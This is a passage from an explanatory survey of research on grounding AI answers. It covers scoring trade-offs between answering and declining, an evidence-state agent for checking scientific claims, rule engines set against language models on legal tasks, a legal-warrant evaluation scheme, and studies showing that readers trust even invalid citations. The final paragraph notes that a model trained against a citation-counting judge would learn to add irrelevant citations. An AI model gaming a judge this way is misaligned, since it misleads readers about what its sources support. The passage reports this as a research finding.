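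Suppose the organiser asks how many people the hall seats, and the prompt contains both of the venue's emails, an older one giving 120 and a newer one giving 80. The model may answer 120 if the emails are undated. If source tags with dates are enough for it to answer 80, the full system's checks cannot improve the answer further. A study that compared the full system only with plain answers would wrongly attribute the improvement to those checks instead of the dates.

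A plain model can use extra computing too, so the comparison should give both systems the same amount. If the full system makes ten model calls per question, the plain model should also get ten. It could answer ten times, then give the most common answer or decline when the answers disagree.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a plain model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. With checking, the same model gets 67 right and 3 wrong, and declines 30. Under the scoring rule described earlier (1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong answer), the totals are

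plain: 80 − 20L

checked: 67 − 3L

Checking loses 13 right answers and avoids 17 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one does harm L, checking is better when 17L > 13, or when L is more than about 0.76.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Plain | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 64 |
| 3 | 20 | 58 |
| 9 | −100 | 40 |

This calculation includes no penalty for declining or checking. If the organiser has to phone the venue each time the assistant declines, and each call carries a penalty of 0.2, the break-even point rises to (13 + 6)/17, or 1.12. If each of the 100 checks also carries a penalty of 0.02, it rises to 1.24.

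The totals don't show whether the checks achieved more than simple caution would. Having the plain model decline its 30 least confident answers would test this, because both versions would then answer 70 questions. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it will keep about 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, far worse than the checked version's 67 and 3. If its confidence tracks accuracy fairly well, it might keep 64 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Declining would then account for 14 of the 17 avoided errors, and the checks for only three.

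At equal coverage, the version with more right answers also has fewer wrong ones, so which version is better no longer depends on L. A full comparison repeats this at several levels of coverage, because one version may do better when both answer half the questions and the other when both answer nearly all of them.

### An evidence state for scientific claims

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It uses 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, such as the claim that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The system searches the literature and answers "support", "refute" or "uncertain", and the databases supply the right answer.

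ProClaim keeps an *evidence state*, a file outside the model's context. The file lists the papers found so far and the facts extracted from them, each with a link to its source and a label for whether it supports the claim. After each round of searching, a separate judge scores how sufficient the evidence is. The agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

All systems below used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning turned off. The percentages are averages over all claims, calculated from the published results for each database. "Wrong" may include a few missing answers.

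| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Input tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 37% | 14% | 50% | 200 |
| Five retrieved abstracts | 47% | 34% | 19% | 2,000 |
| ReAct, a simple search agent | 64% | 15% | 22% | 128,000 |
| Codex | 68% | 18% | 15% | 276,000 |
| Claude Code | 68% | 15% | 17% | 279,000 |
| ProClaim | 73% | 15% | 12% | 739,000 |

Retrieval alone raised the share of right answers by ten percentage points and the share of wrong answers by twenty, so it beats plain answers only if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. The test's definition of "refute" also covers claims for which a thorough search finds no support, but the model had only five abstracts and often treated a lack of support in them as a refutation.

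ProClaim made about as many errors per question as the plain model, but it answered far more questions. About 17% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 27% of the plain model's. The plain model was at a disadvantage, though, because Ai and colleagues had removed many claims that a small model could judge without searching.

ProClaim's five-point lead over Claude Code and Codex is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it comes largely from the 85 claims about nuclear physics. "Support" was the right answer to 77 of those, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 91%, compared with ProClaim's 52%. ProClaim also used more than twice as many input tokens as either Claude Code or Codex, not counting those used by a smaller model that extracted the facts. Much of this input was repeated text, which is cheaper to process.

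A further experiment on 200 of the claims tested the evidence state itself. Two control agents used the same model and search tools as ProClaim and also split claims into parts, but they kept everything they read in their context. One also received extracted facts. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| What the model worked from | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing retrieved | 71 | 11 | 118 |
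| Search agent, no evidence state | 119 | 12 | 69 |
| The same, with extracted facts | 126 | 12 | 62 |
| ProClaim's papers, as abstracts | 130 | 24 | 46 |
| ProClaim's papers, as full text | 139 | 32 | 29 |
| ProClaim's papers, as extracted facts | 153 | 29 | 18 |
| ProClaim, full loop | 154 | 25 | 21 |

Ai and colleagues compare the share of right answers, which is 77% for ProClaim and 60% and 63% for the two controls (p = 0.0012). This measure scores declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. ProClaim also made twice as many errors as either control. It gave 28 more right answers than the stronger control and 13 more wrong ones, so if a right answer earns one point, ProClaim scores higher only when the penalty for an error is below about 2.2 points. At a penalty of 3 points, which corresponds to a 75% confidence target, ProClaim scores 79 and the control 90.

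The evidence state therefore made the agent answer more often, and about two thirds of the extra answers were right. It is unclear whether ProClaim would still lead at equal coverage, because testing this would require a confidence score for each verdict.

The results for extracted facts are clearer. The model got more claims right when it read short facts extracted from the papers than when it read the same papers' abstracts or full texts (p = 0.024). A single model call with those facts did almost as well as the full loop that had collected them.

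The choice of judge mattered less. With a small judge trained for the purpose, the agent got 77% right, compared with 65% when it was told to use all four rounds. On the three databases where the small judge did best, the agent got 83% right with it and 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.50).

### Written rules or the model's own judgement

Some questions depend more on applying rules to evidence than on finding it. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) compares two ways to apply the rules. In the plain version, a model reads a law or insurance policy along with the facts of a case, and decides. In the structured version, a model first turns the text into formal rules linked to the source passages. Ordinary software, called a rule engine, then applies the rules to each case.

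The hard part is exceptions to exceptions. In a simplified version of one policy, the insurer does not pay for property that builders damage to reach a defect. There is an exception for projects worth at least £100 million, but it does not apply to design defects unless the project is worth at least £500 million. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under a similar invented law on spacecraft crews. It failed the other seven on every attempt, so asking again would not have helped.

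A better test uses LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each case and filled in the facts, and the engine applied the rules. The plain models answered the same questions directly. The researchers chose three of the nine tasks because they suited the engine and picked the other six at random.

| Tasks | Cases | Rule engine | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
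| Three chosen | 99 | 97.0% | 75.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
| Six random | 850 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 59.5% |
| All nine | 949 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 62.7% |

Across all nine tasks, the engine was significantly better than each plain model. On the six random tasks, it had no significant advantage over Sonnet (p = 0.24) or Opus (p = 0.053), and its large lead over GPT-5.4 came mostly from a poor prompt. Most of the random tasks involve deciding whether a single clause or post fits a category, which leaves the engine little to do.

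The clearest evidence for the engine comes from comparing the same model with and without it. On 94 questions about hearsay, Sonnet was right 76.6% of the time alone and 90.4% with the engine. Opus was right 83.0% of the time alone and 86.2% with it. Rules therefore seem to help when a decision combines several conditions, and to help a stronger model less. The source links allow a lawyer to check a rule against the law, but these results do not measure their value, because the engine would reach the same decisions without them.

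### Choices that favour the grounded system

Simpson and colleagues developed the engine at their company, Aethis, and are unusually open about the weaknesses of their tests. The same weaknesses affect much of the research on grounding.

Some designers wrote their own tests. The engine scored 100% on the company's 225 cases, but the rules it ran also defined the right answers. The 24 cases in He and Yu have the same problem. The choice of tasks also made a large difference on LegalBench, where the engine led Sonnet by 21 percentage points on the chosen tasks and by one on the random ones.

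The facts in those 225 cases came as error-free, completed fields, such as the project's value and the type of defect. A real claim arrives as letters and reports, which a model may misread before any rule applies. The main runs of Grounded Continuation and the synthetic tests of the Transactional Research Ledger also skipped this reading step.

**Weak baselines.** LegalBench's standard prompt includes worked examples, which led GPT-5.4 to answer "yes" to 304 of the 308 questions in one task. Removing the examples raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 92.9% on the 154 questions used for scoring. The engine scored 97.4%, so its lead shrank from 43.5 points to 4.5. The engine's designers had refined its instructions on other cases from each task, and for the three chosen tasks they had also seen the cases used for scoring. But more effort on a prompt does not always help. A prompt that warned Opus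 4.6 about exceptions lowered its score on the spacecraft cases from 61 to 44, because the model began to approve people who did not qualify.

A fault in the testing software can also lower a baseline's score. An early version of the study reported that GPT-5.3 scored 27% on 11 insurance cases, but the software had cut off some replies and counted them as errors. The corrected score was 64%. The researchers also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 did badly with little reasoning, after it got 11 out of 11 right when they repeated the test.

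Comparisons between a rule engine and language models can go out of date because model scores change. Opus 4.6 scored 61 on the 68 spacecraft cases in March 2026 and 67 in April, under the same name and with the same prompt. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all made no errors on 74 insurance cases. On 20 harder cases, the engine and GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort both scored 20, while three other model settings scored 18 or 19. A fixed rule engine will give the same answer next month, but a model may not, so a fair comparison has to run both at the same time, on current models.

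Simpson and colleagues report that the engine takes under a millisecond per decision and costs almost nothing, compared with two to five seconds and about two cents for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude the time and money spent writing the rules and having a model fill in the facts. Their comparisons also require a yes or no answer, so they cannot show whether either version declines to answer when it should.

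### Scoring legal answers by warrant

A score of right, wrong or declined is too coarse for many useful answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a model whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model's answer is yes, with a citation to a rule that gives 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The citation is genuine and on the right topic, but it doesn't support the answer.

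In one proposed method, an evaluator first draws up a *claim ledger*, a list of every claim in the answer that could change what the user does. Each entry names the legal source offered for the claim and records the place, date and stage of the case. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the case, be current, and have the legal force the answer gives it. The evaluator then assigns one of seven labels.

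| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and the case meets its conditions. |
| Inferential support | The claim follows through a definition, exception or cross-reference. |
| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim or one part of it. |
| Contradiction | The source shows that the claim is wrong. |
| No address | The source covers the topic but not the claim. |
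| Out of scope | The source does not apply to this place, date or type of case. |
| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none settles the question. |

A separate F1 score measures how the system responds. The system can answer, narrow the claim, ask for missing facts, warn, decline, or correct a false assumption, and a good response may combine several of these acts. Both missing and unnecessary acts lower the score. If the ideal response would narrow, ask and warn, a response that only narrows and warns gets 0.8 out of 1.

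Some errors override this score. A response that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero, even if it includes many sensible warnings. Refusing entirely gets only limited credit when a narrower answer was possible. A public legal assistant could therefore explain how appeals work and ask who the other party is before stating a deadline, which would score better than guessing or refusing.

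Taranukhin and Shwartz have so far tested their proposal only in a small trial. They wrote six questions and three answers to each, then labelled 42 pairs of claims and sources. They did not take the answers from a model, but wrote them to contain the errors that the labels describe. The trial shows that people can apply the labels, but not that the scores predict harm or rank real systems better.

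A first full version with 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert work. Taranukhin and Shwartz say their case would be weaker if the new scores rarely changed the results of existing tests.

### How readers respond to citations and doubt

An accurate account of the evidence is useful only if readers respond to it sensibly. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. They randomly varied how the answers looked. Adding references made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and invalid or invented references increased both as much as valid ones did.

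Showing uncertainty had the opposite effect. One group saw answers with coloured highlighting, in which orange marked text where the model had low confidence and, in some answers, green also marked text where it had high confidence. Both designs lowered trust, and orange alone lowered it more. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a reason to add references and hide doubts. Li and Aral measured trust but not whether people's beliefs became more accurate, and coloured highlighting may work differently from a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

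Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also found that citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust. They may have noticed that the citations didn't match the answers, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

More detailed evidence can make readers cautious without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 NASA researchers edit drafts written by a model, with a chatbot to answer questions about the source papers. For one draft, the chatbot gave ordinary citations. For the other, an interface split the chatbot's answers into claims, linked them to evidence, and marked unsupported claims and points the answers had left out.

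| Measure | Ordinary citations | Claims linked to evidence | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |

The participants trusted the model less but kept just as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to the effort of using the crowded interface under time pressure. However, similarity to the draft is a crude measure of editing because correcting one wrong number barely changes it, and the researchers did not count how many errors people fixed.

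The evidence is more mixed on whether such cues help people judge answers correctly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful because they reduced reliance on wrong answers while supporting reliance on right ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them tell good answers from bad.

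People also tend to prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared replies from two anonymous models with web search. Replies with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. In a statistical model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

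These are correlations, and irrelevant citations may have been more common in answers that people liked for other reasons. But together with the experiments, they suggest that many readers notice a citation without checking what it supports. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) similarly concludes that people take citations as a quick sign of truth rather than as an invitation to check.

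It is less clear whether model judges share this weakness, because all the votes in Search Arena came from people. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues showing that human and model preferences can both favour formatting and length over content, but the study did not specifically concern unsupported citations. Miroyan and colleagues suggest training automatic judges on the Search Arena votes, possibly combined with objective measures of quality. Without a separate check on whether each source supports its claim, such a judge would probably learn to reward irrelevant citations, and a model trained to score well with it would learn to add them.
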